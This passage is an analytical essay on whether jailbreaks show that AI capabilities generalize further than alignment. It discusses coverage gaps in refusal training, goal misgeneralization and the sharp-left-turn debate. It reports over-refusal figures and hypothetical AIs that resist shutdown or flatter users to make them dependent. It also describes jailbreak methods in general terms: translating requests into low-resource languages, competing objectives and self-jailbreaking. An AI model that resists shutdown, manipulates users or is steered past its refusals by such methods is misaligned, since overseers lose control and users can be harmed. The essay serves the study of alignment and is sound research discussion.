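# Do jailbreaks show that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment?

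## What are refusal training, jailbreaks and coverage gaps?

Developers train large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release, and much of the research since then has studied what attackers can get out of a model and how to prevent this misuse. Some AI safety researchers also treat jailbreaks as evidence about whether a system's good behavior carries over to situations that its training did not include. They worry that its abilities will carry over but its alignment (roughly, how closely its goals match its developers' intentions) will not. Judging whether jailbreaks support this worry requires knowing how models learn to refuse.

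### From pretraining to safety training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts its internal parameters to predict each next token. Any text can be used, because the correct answer is the token that comes next, so developers gather trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some of every human language that appears often enough in the text. The resulting program continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions and has not been specifically trained to decline them.

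Instruction tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. They often then train it on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, or reward answers that pass an automatic check. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model how developers want it to respond to harmful requests. Refusal training is the part that teaches it to decline. Accounts usually describe safety training as the last step, but developers tend to mix it in with the rest of instruction tuning.

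Pretraining uses far more data than the training that follows it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), everything from instruction tuning onward used 45 billion, less than a hundredth as many. Only a small part of that concerned safety. In the first round of instruction tuning for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 4 percent of the prompts (89,642 of 2,268,468) were safety prompts. A single collection of mathematics problems supplied more than eight times as many, counting repeats.

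For preventing jailbreaks, the variety of safety training data matters more than its volume. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model pretrained on text from 1,811 languages. Safety data is hard to extend to that many languages because someone has to create it. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) list the obstacles: native speakers willing to write harmful requests are expensive and slow to recruit, machine translation misses the locally specific details of a harm, and a language model asked to translate harmful requests often refuses. To avoid these refusals, they removed the harmful words from each request, translated the remaining template and then filled in the blanks. Their training corpus, built to widen coverage, has more than a million prompts but covers only 44 languages.

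Developers can work on safety during pretraining instead of leaving it until the end. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to a small model's pretraining text, at about 1 percent of the total, and found that the effect on the model's answers lasted through later training. So the contrast between very broad pretraining and narrow safety training describes common practice, which developers could change.

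### Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success rates

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to help with a request. Many companies also place separate filters around a model to check its inputs and outputs, and some definitions of a jailbreak cover both refusals and filters. Microsoft, for example, defines a jailbreak as a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, as Kumari reports in *Explained*. The question here is what training teaches a model, so only the model's own refusals count. Whether a filter catches a harmful answer the model has already written doesn't show how far refusal training generalized.

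*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the standard test for jailbreaks. A researcher takes a request P that the model is supposed to refuse, submits an altered version P′, and checks whether the model gives an on-topic response to P. Wei and colleagues sorted the results by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. Because some results were unclear, including those where the model failed to understand the input, the refusal and success rates need not add up to 100 percent.

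The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. It is easy to read too much into this number. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as a success whether or not it was accurate, so their rates measure how often refusal failed and leave open how useful the answers were. A low rate can also come cheap, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Careful studies therefore report over-refusal as well, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered only 0.4 percent of translated harmful requests, but it also declined 31.8 percent of requests labeled harmless. (That second figure may run high: human raters agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels.)

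### What a coverage gap is

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it later receives. Language models are trained in several stages on different data, so an input can resemble the pretraining data but differ from the refusal training data.

Suppose a user asks a model in English which tools would cut down a stop sign, a mild example from Wei and colleagues, and the model refuses. The user then asks the same thing in Swahili, in which the model is fluent, and gets a list of tools. The pretraining data included Swahili text, but the refusal training included little or none. Swahili requests are therefore a coverage gap, a kind of input that the model can handle but on which its refusal training does not reliably work.

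Both halves of the definition are needed, because if the model could not read Swahili, its failure to refuse would show only that it had not understood the question. A gap can be partial, since the model may still refuse many Swahili requests. Gaps can also affect people who are not attempting a jailbreak. For example, a Yoruba speaker who writes to a chatbot in Yoruba may get less protection than an English speaker.

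Researchers have measured such gaps repeatedly. Neuwinger and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to Olmo 3.1 32B. The model answered none of them in English, but it answered an average of 13.7 percent when they were translated into several dozen other languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found a much wider gap in three smaller and older models. The study compared high-resource languages such as English and Chinese with Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, which are low-resource, meaning that a model's training data contains little text in them. Developers seldom publish what their training data contains, so the study instead counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

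On average the three models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in the low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so the drop was not simply due to a uniform failure to understand those languages. This does not prove they understood the requests well, because a model can try to answer a question it has half understood. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled the responses. It agreed with human raters on 92.5 percent of a 600-item sample, and when it was wrong, it had more often labeled a response a refusal that was not one than missed a real refusal.

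Finding out whether a model has a gap in a given language requires testing it. In the same tests where the success rate against Olmo rose from zero, the rate against Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5 percent both in English and in translation, and the rate against Llama 3.3 70B was higher in English (13.0 percent) than in other languages (5.3 percent).

The usual explanation for observed coverage gaps is mismatched generalization, the theory that safety training reaches fewer kinds of input than capability training does. Wei and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, along with experiments on encoded and otherwise disguised requests. Capability here means what a model is able to do, such as understand a language, write code or plan.

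The same paper described another cause of jailbreaks, called competing objectives. Here, safety training covers the input, but another trained aim, such as following the user's instructions, outweighs it. For example, a request in plain English can insist on a form of answer that leaves no room for a refusal. Such a request can succeed even when there is no gap in coverage.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this two-cause account a "prominent hypothesis" and considers the reasons for safeguard failures still poorly understood. Wei and colleagues could confirm the account only indirectly, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its training data. Developers still don't disclose the alignment data and objectives for most released models, as *Apertus 1.5* (2026) points out. So when researchers say that a commercial model's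 safety training left out some kind of input, they have usually inferred the gap from the failure it is supposed to explain. With open models such as Olmo 3, anyone can check the training data for such gaps.

### Two senses of "alignment"

In much of the jailbreak literature, "alignment" or "safety alignment" means that a model behaves as trained on familiar inputs, refusing harmful requests and answering the rest. Researchers who worry about more advanced systems usually mean that a model's aims match its developers' intentions. A model could be aligned in the first sense but not the second, and its answers to familiar inputs wouldn't reveal the difference. The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* centers on this contrast. It argues that models have learned narrow proxies that produce correct refusals on the training distribution,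 but have never internalized the rule against helping people do serious harm.

Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. They fine-tuned their small models on the Olmo 3 instruction data, which include 150,000 safety examples, mainly about misuse by users rather than misbehavior by the AI itself. After this and a round of preference tuning, the standard model still chose the bad option 34 percent of the time on the main set of questions. The model whose pretraining text included documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9 percent of the time after identical fine-tuning. Those documents covered scenarios similar to the questions, and choosing between two written options is weak evidence of a model's aims. Even so, extensive refusal training evidently left much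 of the standard model's tendency to choose bad actions unchanged.

The broader claim is that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment under distribution shift. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* is a recent statement of this claim. It attributes the difference to neural network training's bias toward simple solutions, which it argues favors continued competence more than continued good behavior.

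How strongly a coverage gap supports this claim depends on what "alignment" means. In the behavioral sense, the stop-sign case is a direct example, because the ability to answer carried over to Swahili and the trained habit of refusing did not. If alignment means having the right aims, the case supports the claim only if whether the model refuses reveals what it acts to bring about. That assumption needs an argument, because a model with no aims about harm, only a habit of declining English requests that look a certain way, would show the same gap. A model that does act to avoid harm but mistakes the Swahili request for a harmless one would show it too.

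## Why might capabilities generalize further than alignment, and why might they not?

The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is older than most research on jailbreaks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known case for it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), several months before ChatGPT came out. He argued from what training teaches and from the history of human evolution, and his critics have mostly answered him on those grounds, with little discussion of refusals on either side.

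### One kind of competence, many possible goals

Soares predicts that a team will at some point build an AI that generalizes so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without specific training in its most impressive feats. He calls this point the "sharp left turn", and he expects the system's alignment to fail just as its capabilities rapidly increase. He compares the AI's generalization to that of humans, who reached the Moon even though natural selection had never selected for skill in rocket engineering.

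Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment because many different training tasks push an AI toward the same general skills. An AI that learns a strategy game and an AI that learns to write software both do better if they form accurate beliefs and notice when a plan is failing. These skills keep working elsewhere because they reflect how the world works. Soares compares them with the laws of arithmetic, which hold for apples and for everything else people count. He calls capability an "attractor well" because training leads to it from many starting points.

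However, these skills can serve any goal. Good planning can help someone cure a disease or spread one. Soares calls the goal a free parameter, meaning that the rest of the system doesn't determine it. Becoming a better planner therefore doesn't bring an AI's goal closer to what its developers want. They have to set the goal through training, and they can get it slightly wrong while the AI still scores well on every task they give it.

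Soares also makes the stronger claim that growing competence will damage whatever alignment a system had. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AIs in video games and simulations. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that they will accept shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they will avoid large side effects. They also learn to answer moral questions correctly. The training works until one system becomes far more capable and can work out that it will achieve more of almost any goal if nobody switches it off. Soares expects it to stop accepting shutdown. Its training against wishful thinking still holds, however, because clear thinking helps with whatever goal it has.

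His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning that they and their relatives passed on more copies of their genes. Apes could not reason about fitness, so they evolved substitutes for a desire for it, such as hunger and pleasure in sex. In the environment of the time, those substitutes produced much the same behavior as a desire for fitness would have. Humans later became able to understand fitness but did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

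The weaker claim, that competence doesn't determine a system's goal, implies only that developers have to do separate work to get the goal right. A goal they did get right could still last. Soares needs the stronger claim to show that it wouldn't. His OpenMind story supports that claim by assuming that the system's real goal was something else all along and that it accepted shutdown only by reflex. A system that really wanted its developers to stay in control would have much less reason to resist them, however well it planned.

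Soares says he is summarizing his position more than defending it, and he grants that human developers can foresee problems, which natural selection could not. He also thinks most of the early warning evidence is already in, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, which he admits is an awkward feature of his view. A technical understanding of how intelligence works could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say in advance which levels.

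### Which errors does the world correct?

In 2022, Ramana Kumar published a list of nine reasons for the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment and seven against it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Steven Byrnes, 2025), a review of the debate, recommends the list as a summary. Several of the nine reasons restate Soares's arguments, but the list also adds an argument from simplicity. A short set of principles may be enough to specify good reasoning, whereas a specification of what humans want would be long and detailed. If training favors simple solutions, it will produce competence before it produces the right goal.

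Kumar also lists a conflict between capability and corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct or stop it. A plan that works in a difficult environment has to get around obstacles, and an attempt to change the plan is an obstacle too. This would explain why it might be hard to train a system to want to stay under human control. Kumar's list also includes an economic argument that companies earn more, at least early on, by making systems more capable than by making them better aligned, and that data about the world is cheaper than data about human preferences. Laws or customers could change these incentives.

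The idea that later writers have developed most is that training gives a model better feedback on its beliefs than on its goals. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that reality "hits back" at false beliefs. A false belief leads a model to make wrong predictions, which training corrects, but a model with the wrong goal can behave perfectly on every training example and so receive no correction.

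A 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire extends this point, first by arguing that training for capabilities tolerates more mistakes than training for values. General ability lowers almost any training loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records but loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still gain knowledge. But if human raters reward agreeable answers slightly more than sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable, and further training on the same ratings will not make it sincere.

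The essay then gives an example of how a model could correct for such a flaw while working. Suppose the answers to logarithm problems in its training data nearly always began with the digit 2. The model learns to calculate logarithms properly, but also to start its answers with 2. When it needs the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.70, it writes 2.70. A program that converts this back gets about 500, a tenth of the right value, and a simulation of a suspension bridge that depends on the number gives absurd results. Since the model's goal is a working simulation, it looks for the error, traces it to the logarithm and recalculates without relying on its first answer. The model has worked around the flaw without retraining, though the flaw may still be in its parameters.

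Now suppose the same model has a flawed value. Its trainers wanted it to be kind, but the raters gave slightly higher scores to flattery, and the model came to want to seem kind and to make people dependent on it. It may well notice that it wants people to be dependent on it. But this desire doesn't make programs crash or bridges fall down, so whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on its other desires, which came from the same imperfect training.

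This contrast seems right for logarithms, but it is weaker elsewhere. A model's factual errors get corrected only where it can see evidence that it was wrong, and a model that misjudges a legal strategy may never find out. Byrnes points out that perfect checkers exist for chess and formal proofs, but not for law, economics or moral philosophy. People make progress in those fields by developing a sense of which ideas fit together, which he calls discernment. So ability in these fields also has to generalize far without direct feedback, and whether it does so better than good values is less obvious than in the bridge example.

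People also give models feedback on flawed values. One of Kumar's seven reasons against the claim is that developers collect large amounts of data on harmful and deceptive behavior, and that training on this data shapes a model just as training on other data does. A reader of the list replied that this training only counters failures that somebody notices, and that people are often bad at noticing them, even in hindsight. This reply is strongest for failures that look like good behavior, such as skillful flattery, and weaker for failures that are obvious to anyone who reads the output.

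The Goodfire essay also considers a model that wants to have the values its trainers meant it to have. Such a model would treat its taste for flattery much as it treated the wrong logarithm, because what the trainers meant is a fact it can investigate. The essay answers that trainers first have to instill this desire cleanly enough for it to win out over the model's other desires. That is true, but the task then looks smaller, because developers would need to get one desire right and could leave some of the rest to the model. The essay does not show that training can't instill such a desire.

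Part of the essay's argument is that training itself could favor the wrong values, before any distribution shift. A model with humanlike empathy might spend some of its effort during training wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best thing it could be doing. A model that cared only about the problems would score slightly better, so training would favor it. The essay does not try to measure how large this effect is.

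### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. In an ordinary failure, a walking robot might fall over on an unfamiliar floor, whereas a robot with a misgeneralized goal would keep its balance but walk to the wrong place.

The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). It uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so a player has to learn skills that work in levels it has never seen. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end.

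In the test, the coin appeared in random places. The AI player still got past the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was no longer any reward. Its skill had carried over, but it had apparently never learned to pursue the coin. During training, going for the coin and going to the far right had earned the same reward, so the player had no reason to prefer one over the other.

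The experiment shows that a trained system can stay competent without pursuing the intended goal, which some people had doubted was possible. It provides less evidence about how often this happens. The researchers moved the coin and left the obstacles as they were, so the test changed where the player should go but required no new skills. A shift that also made the jumping harder might have impaired both the player's competence and its pursuit of the coin. The remedy was also fairly simple, since the player missed the coin far less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in a small share of the training levels.

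The CoinRun agent also differs from a language model in that it was trained only on the game. A person playing for the first time would probably guess that the coin mattered, because people know what coins are usually for in games, and a language model's training data includes a great deal about such conventions. Kumar considered such demonstrations only weak support for the broader claim.

### Is judging easier than doing?

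Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whose 2024 post Byrnes takes as a main statement of the opposing view, thinks alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. His thinking began with a remark, in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. In this method, the policy is the model that writes answers, and the reward model scores them, having learned from human ratings which answers people prefer.

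A reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model, and developers put little of their engineering effort into it. Millidge argues that if such a small addition can judge answers well, judging them must be easier than producing them. The addition's size is somewhat misleading, because it relies on the large model's internal states and would be useless without them. But this reliance fits his wider point that a model learns most of what it knows about human values before alignment training starts. People write constantly about what they value, so a model learns about their values by learning to predict their writing.

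Kumar had listed a similar argument against the claim: capability takes a lot of knowledge, while alignment may need only a pointer to something the model already knows. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to adapt to summarizing text. This directly answers the argument from simplicity. A full description of human values may be very long, but if the model already contains one, training only has to find it and connect it to the model's choices.

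Millidge's theoretical reason for expecting alignment to generalize further is that checking is generally easier than producing. Verifying a proof takes far less work than discovering it, and a person can similarly tell that a situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about. Byrnes uses himself as an example: he doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People can therefore have preferences about things they don't know how to do, and an AI that learned those preferences could apply them to actions that nobody yet knows how to take.

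The comparison with proofs works best where people would recognize a bad outcome when they saw it, as with a plague. A proof can be checked against a fixed standard of correctness, but if an AI proposes a new material or a change to a financial system, judging the proposal may require working out its effects over many years, which can be as hard as designing it.

He also thinks very few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Mostly, people don't know what they want, or they know and can't get it. Young children, he says, know what they want even in new situations, long before they can bring it about. This suggests that wants generalize easily, but these are the child's own wants. A toddler who is certain that it wants sweets for dinner is very good at judging outcomes by its own standards, yet its parents would not call it aligned with theirs. Soares worries about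 an AI in the same position, with clear and stable preferences that differ from its developers'.

Millidge's remaining reason is that uncertainty about values is easy to handle. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, whereas an AI that isn't sure how to do something has to explore with care. But this kind of caution also leads some models to decline harmless requests. And it helps only when the AI has doubts, so an AI that is confident a bad outcome is good will still pursue it.

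These arguments mostly concern whether an AI knows human values, while Soares was writing about whether it is moved by them. In a note to his 2022 post, he wrote that language models might do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions, and that anyone who found this reassuring had misunderstood the problem. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he argued that this gives no reason to expect a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence to be more willing than an equally enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood genetic fitness. Soares could accept Millidge's conclusion that AI systems will probably continue to understand human values as they become more capable.

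Training with human feedback can turn knowledge of values into behavior. The reward model's scores shape the policy, so if the reward model generalizes well, developers can train the policy on new kinds of situations without collecting new human ratings each time. This gives Millidge's argument some force against Soares. But it works only if someone runs the reward model on the new situations and trains the policy on the results. When a finished policy meets a new situation in use, its behavior depends only on the habits and motives it already has.

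Millidge also concedes that a policy trained hard against a weaker reward model may find bad answers that score well, and that he does not fully understand how training gives a system values, as opposed to knowledge of values. Most of what worried Soares falls under the second point.

### What does evolution show?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes Soares's main evidence. He accepts that human abilities grew sharply, but he argues that this happened because humans found a way to pass on what they learned, whereas nearly everything earlier animals learned was lost when they died.

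What an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those very slowly. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts twenty years, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step evolution takes. Humans pass on some of what they learn through language and culture. Even if only one part in ten thousand reaches the next generation, culture moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. In his account, the human brain had been improving smoothly, and human capabilities leapt when learning began to accumulate across generations.

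AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, whose parameters keep what it learns, rather than training billions of separate minds and throwing away what each has learned. So there is no comparable store of wasted learning for an AI to draw on. Pope thinks fast progress could still come from AI systems that do AI research or that gather their own training data, and he considers the second riskier. But he expects both to be more gradual than the human leap and to leave room for experiments along the way.

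Pope also rejects the comparison between human desires and alignment failure. Soares's analogy treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope argues that each person's brain learns from scratch, from its own rewards and surprises, so ancient and modern humans are the results of two separate training runs on different data. Unsurprisingly, they behave differently. He sees this as a different situation from a language model meeting a new kind of input after training.

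If Pope is right, human evolution loses most of its value as evidence for a sudden jump. The argument that competence doesn't determine a system's goal still holds, because it doesn't depend on evolution. Pope is also optimistic because alignment methods already carry over when capabilities improve. He lists eight such methods, including training with human feedback, and eleven recent technical advances, such as better rules for choosing a model's size, and expects no pairing of a method with an advance to fail badly. He proposes that researchers pick pairs at random and measure how much the two interfere. This is a good test, but these advances make training more efficient without giving a model new kinds of choices, which is where Soares expects the trouble to arise.

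Other critics question whether humans abandoned evolution's goal. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, whose posts Byrnes discusses, point out that humans have not died out and that most people still want children. Birth rates in many countries are now too low to replace the population, so the success is only partial, but it is still a better result than Soares's version of the story suggests.

### How closely will people supervise?

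Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers a different analogy. A demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be as genetically fit as possible. She gives them brains that learn, along with built-in drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests her design in Africa, and it works. She leaves, and when she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev is like a programmer who writes a learning algorithm and chooses its rewards, which is much closer to what AI developers do than natural selection is.

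Evolution tested humans thoroughly in the only environment that existed, but humans then changed that environment by inventing things. Byrnes attributes this to a loop in which people come up with ideas, pick out the good ones, and build on those without limit. He thinks Pope's account of culture explains how humans pass ideas on but not how they select and accumulate them. An AI that could run the whole loop on its own would keep producing distribution shifts that its developers had never tested. Its abilities would survive these shifts because the loop works in any orderly world, but its motives might not.

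The outcome of Ev's story also depends heavily on her leaving for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can check on their systems more often. Byrnes thinks this is where the two sides really differ. Optimists such as Millidge and Pope picture people working alongside an AI and judging each new option as it comes up. Under those conditions, human preferences can keep pace with the AI's abilities, and alignment generalizes well. Pessimists picture an AI that invents and acts by itself for long periods. Alignment then depends on whether the AI's original motives can withstand many successive changes in what it knows and can do.

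On this reading, much of the disagreement is about how people will use AI in the future. Byrnes leans toward pessimism. He was happy that people in early 2025 mostly used language models as helpers, but he attributed this to a limitation of the models. They could reject a bad idea during a conversation, but they could not remove it from their permanent knowledge and build on the correction, so people had to do that. He expected later systems to do this themselves. Keeping people involved would then mean limiting what the systems could do, and there would be economic pressure not to limit them.

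Byrnes considers two other grounds for hope. An AI might use its inventiveness only on the technical problem it was given, not on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes thinks this is possible but not certain, and that it depends on details of training that nobody knows yet. Unlike Ev, developers might also give the AI the intended goal explicitly, using tools to inspect what it has learned. One reader of his review argued that developers already do this in part, because language models train on a far more detailed guide than a taste for sugar, including case law, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt about what others did to them.

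Byrnes replied that observations of today's models can't settle the matter, because the transition he has in mind had not yet happened. This describes his theory fairly, but it makes the theory hard to test, like Soares's. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes present systems more seriously as evidence. It argues that if their good behavior comes from a mix of drives quite unlike human ones, those drives already produce a fair amount of safe behavior in new situations, and a similar mix might do as well or better in a more powerful system. The essay compares these systems to image classifiers, which can misread a picture in ways no person would. Such errors show that classifiers don't see as people do, but not whether they are reliable enough for the job.

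## How does the argument from jailbreaks to the broader claim run?

Within days of ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, people were treating jailbreaks as a warning about more capable AI. OpenAI had worked hard to make the chatbot refuse certain requests, yet users got past its refusals by encoding a request or asking for the answer in a silly style of speech. Critics concluded that a leading company could not control its own product. Some expected OpenAI to fix most of these failures eventually, and worried more that a single failure in a later system would be disastrous. That worry doesn't depend on how far alignment generalizes, since a system that failed at random once in a million requests would also justify it.

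A later version of the argument draws a conclusion about what models learn. Jérémy Andréoletti posted it on the online forum LessWrong on February 16, 2026, under the title *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. He argues against "alignment by default", the view that AI systems will pick up human values fairly easily because those values are everywhere in their training data. He associates this view with Quintin Pope, the critic of the evolution analogy, among others.

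### The five premises

The essay is short and informal, but its argument has five premises:

1. The rule is simple. "Don't help people cause obvious serious harm" is easy to state, training data contains many examples of people living by it, and safety training reinforces it.
2. The training signal is clear. No rater marks instructions for making a nerve agent as a good answer.
3. The model knows that the request is harmful, even while it is answering.
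4. Developers have strong financial, regulatory and reputational incentives to fix the failures.
5. The failures persist. Developers block one technique, users find another, and new models fall within days of release.

The argument works by elimination. Each of the first four premises rules out an alternative explanation for the failures: that the rule was too subtle to learn, that training rewarded the wrong thing, that the model didn't realize what the user was asking for, or that nobody had tried hard enough. Andréoletti concludes that the remaining explanation is inner misalignment, in which training rewards the right behavior but the model acquires a different aim that happens to produce that behavior. He calls this goal misgeneralization, which would make it the same kind of failure as that of the CoinRun player that ran past its coin.

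That comparison is incomplete because the essay doesn't identify what a jailbroken model pursues instead of avoiding harm, whereas anyone watching the CoinRun player could see that it was heading for the end of the level. An obvious candidate is doing what the user asks, which developers also train for, so the failure might be a case of competing objectives.

The premises also differ in strength. The rule is simple to state, but developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests and still help novelists, nurses and security researchers, whose questions can look much the same. Andréoletti avoids this difficulty by considering only blatant requests, such as one for help hacking a hospital. This makes the premise more plausible, but failures on borderline requests then don't count toward his conclusion.

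Events since February have supported the premise about incentives. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government apparently believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws. According to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, the government lifted its restrictions on June 30, by which time Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique. The suspected jailbreak had kept Anthropic's best public model off the market for more than two weeks.

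However, developers put more effort into preventing some harms than others. Xander Davies leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that tries to jailbreak new models, often in cooperation with the companies that make them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment by the companies. Neglect is therefore still a reasonable explanation for many of the easiest failures, including some that a person would consider blatant.

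Davies's team had jailbroken every model it had tried, which fits the premise that failures persist. By mid-2026, results varied more between models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test in which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It sought universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber weapons. It found hundreds that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

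The premise still holds despite this result, because the attacks were deliberately basic and Amazon researchers had already found a narrower way past Fable 5's safeguards. But some models are now much harder to jailbreak than others. Their resistance may also come from something other than refusal training, since Davies lists separate filters among the investments that have made models harder to attack.

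The essay bases its premise that the model knows the request is harmful mainly on the plausible guess that a model that has read the whole internet should know what people would frown on. Researchers can test this by examining a model's internal activations. In a footnote, Andréoletti grants that someone might call jailbreaks a mere failure of adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors. An image classifier that mistakes an altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon has this problem, and nobody concludes that it has the wrong aims. He replies that the description doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway, but this reply fails if the models don't know the rule.

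In another footnote, he concedes that solving jailbreaks would not show that alignment is easy. He would count a solution as only weak evidence for the optimists, because succeeding after many years of trial and error is different from succeeding easily at the start.

### From narrow coverage to a failure of alignment

The essay concludes that current systems do not converge on human values, even simple and heavily reinforced ones, and that this is real evidence against alignment being easy or natural. This conclusion is weaker than the broader claim, because alignment could be hard and still succeed. Jailbreaks might be used to support at least three conclusions about generalization, which require different premises.

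The most modest conclusion is that refusal training covers too few kinds of input. This conclusion requires only that failures persist on inputs the model understands. It doesn't depend on the rule being simple or on developers having tried hard to teach it.

This conclusion doesn't explain every jailbreak. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) found that an attack on one model is more likely to work on another if the two represent text in similar ways internally. The study then trained one model only on another's answers to harmless prompts. Attacks developed on this imitator became more likely to work on the original, although the imitator had never seen the original refuse anything. The study takes this to mean that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent context, not merely safety training that fails to generalize. Both could be true, since a flaw in representations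 may explain why attacks transfer, while missing training data remains the natural explanation for a model that refuses in English and answers in Swahili.

A stronger conclusion is that what models learn in post-training, meaning everything from instruction tuning onward, usually generalizes less far than what they learn in pretraining. This follows only if refusal is typical of what post-training teaches. One plausible mechanism is that predicting internet text requires broad abilities that a network uses in many places, whereas a small local change may be enough to make it refuse the usual phrasings of a harmful request. Training would tend to find the small change first, leaving the ability intact for any request that doesn't trigger the refusal.

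But a successful jailbreak also contains evidence against this conclusion. When a model gives an organized, helpful answer to a harmful question in Swahili, it is behaving like an assistant, which post-training also taught it to do. A model fresh from pretraining might have continued the question with more questions. So the habit of answering carried over to Swahili even though the habit of refusing did not. Answering may carry over more easily because web text is full of questions followed by answers, whereas refusing often goes against what the model would otherwise write. If so, the lesson applies to training that opposes pretraining, not to post-training in general.

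Soares draws the strongest conclusion, that alignment will fail when capabilities leap, from other evidence. Reaching it from jailbreaks requires assuming that refusals reveal a model's aims, that a leap in ability resembles a change in the form of a request, and that developers won't repair the problem first. None of Andréoletti's five premises concerns a leap. In a typical jailbreak, the model's abilities stay the same while an attacker searches for wording that gets around its training, whereas in Soares's scenario the system's abilities grow and no attacker is needed.

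*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes an intermediate case. It found that models trained to reason through harmless mathematics or coding problems could then reason their way out of refusing harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. Training for ability unintentionally weakened a safety behavior, which is part of what Soares predicts. The case is still far from his scenario, because the model was excusing the user, not pursuing an aim of its own. Developers can also measure this weakening before they release a model.

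A commenter objected to Andréoletti that a language model can play many characters, some better behaved than others. Andréoletti replied that jailbreaks are strong evidence that developers can't easily make the well-behaved character dominate under attack, but only weak evidence that the character itself is misaligned.

### How much evidence is a coverage gap?

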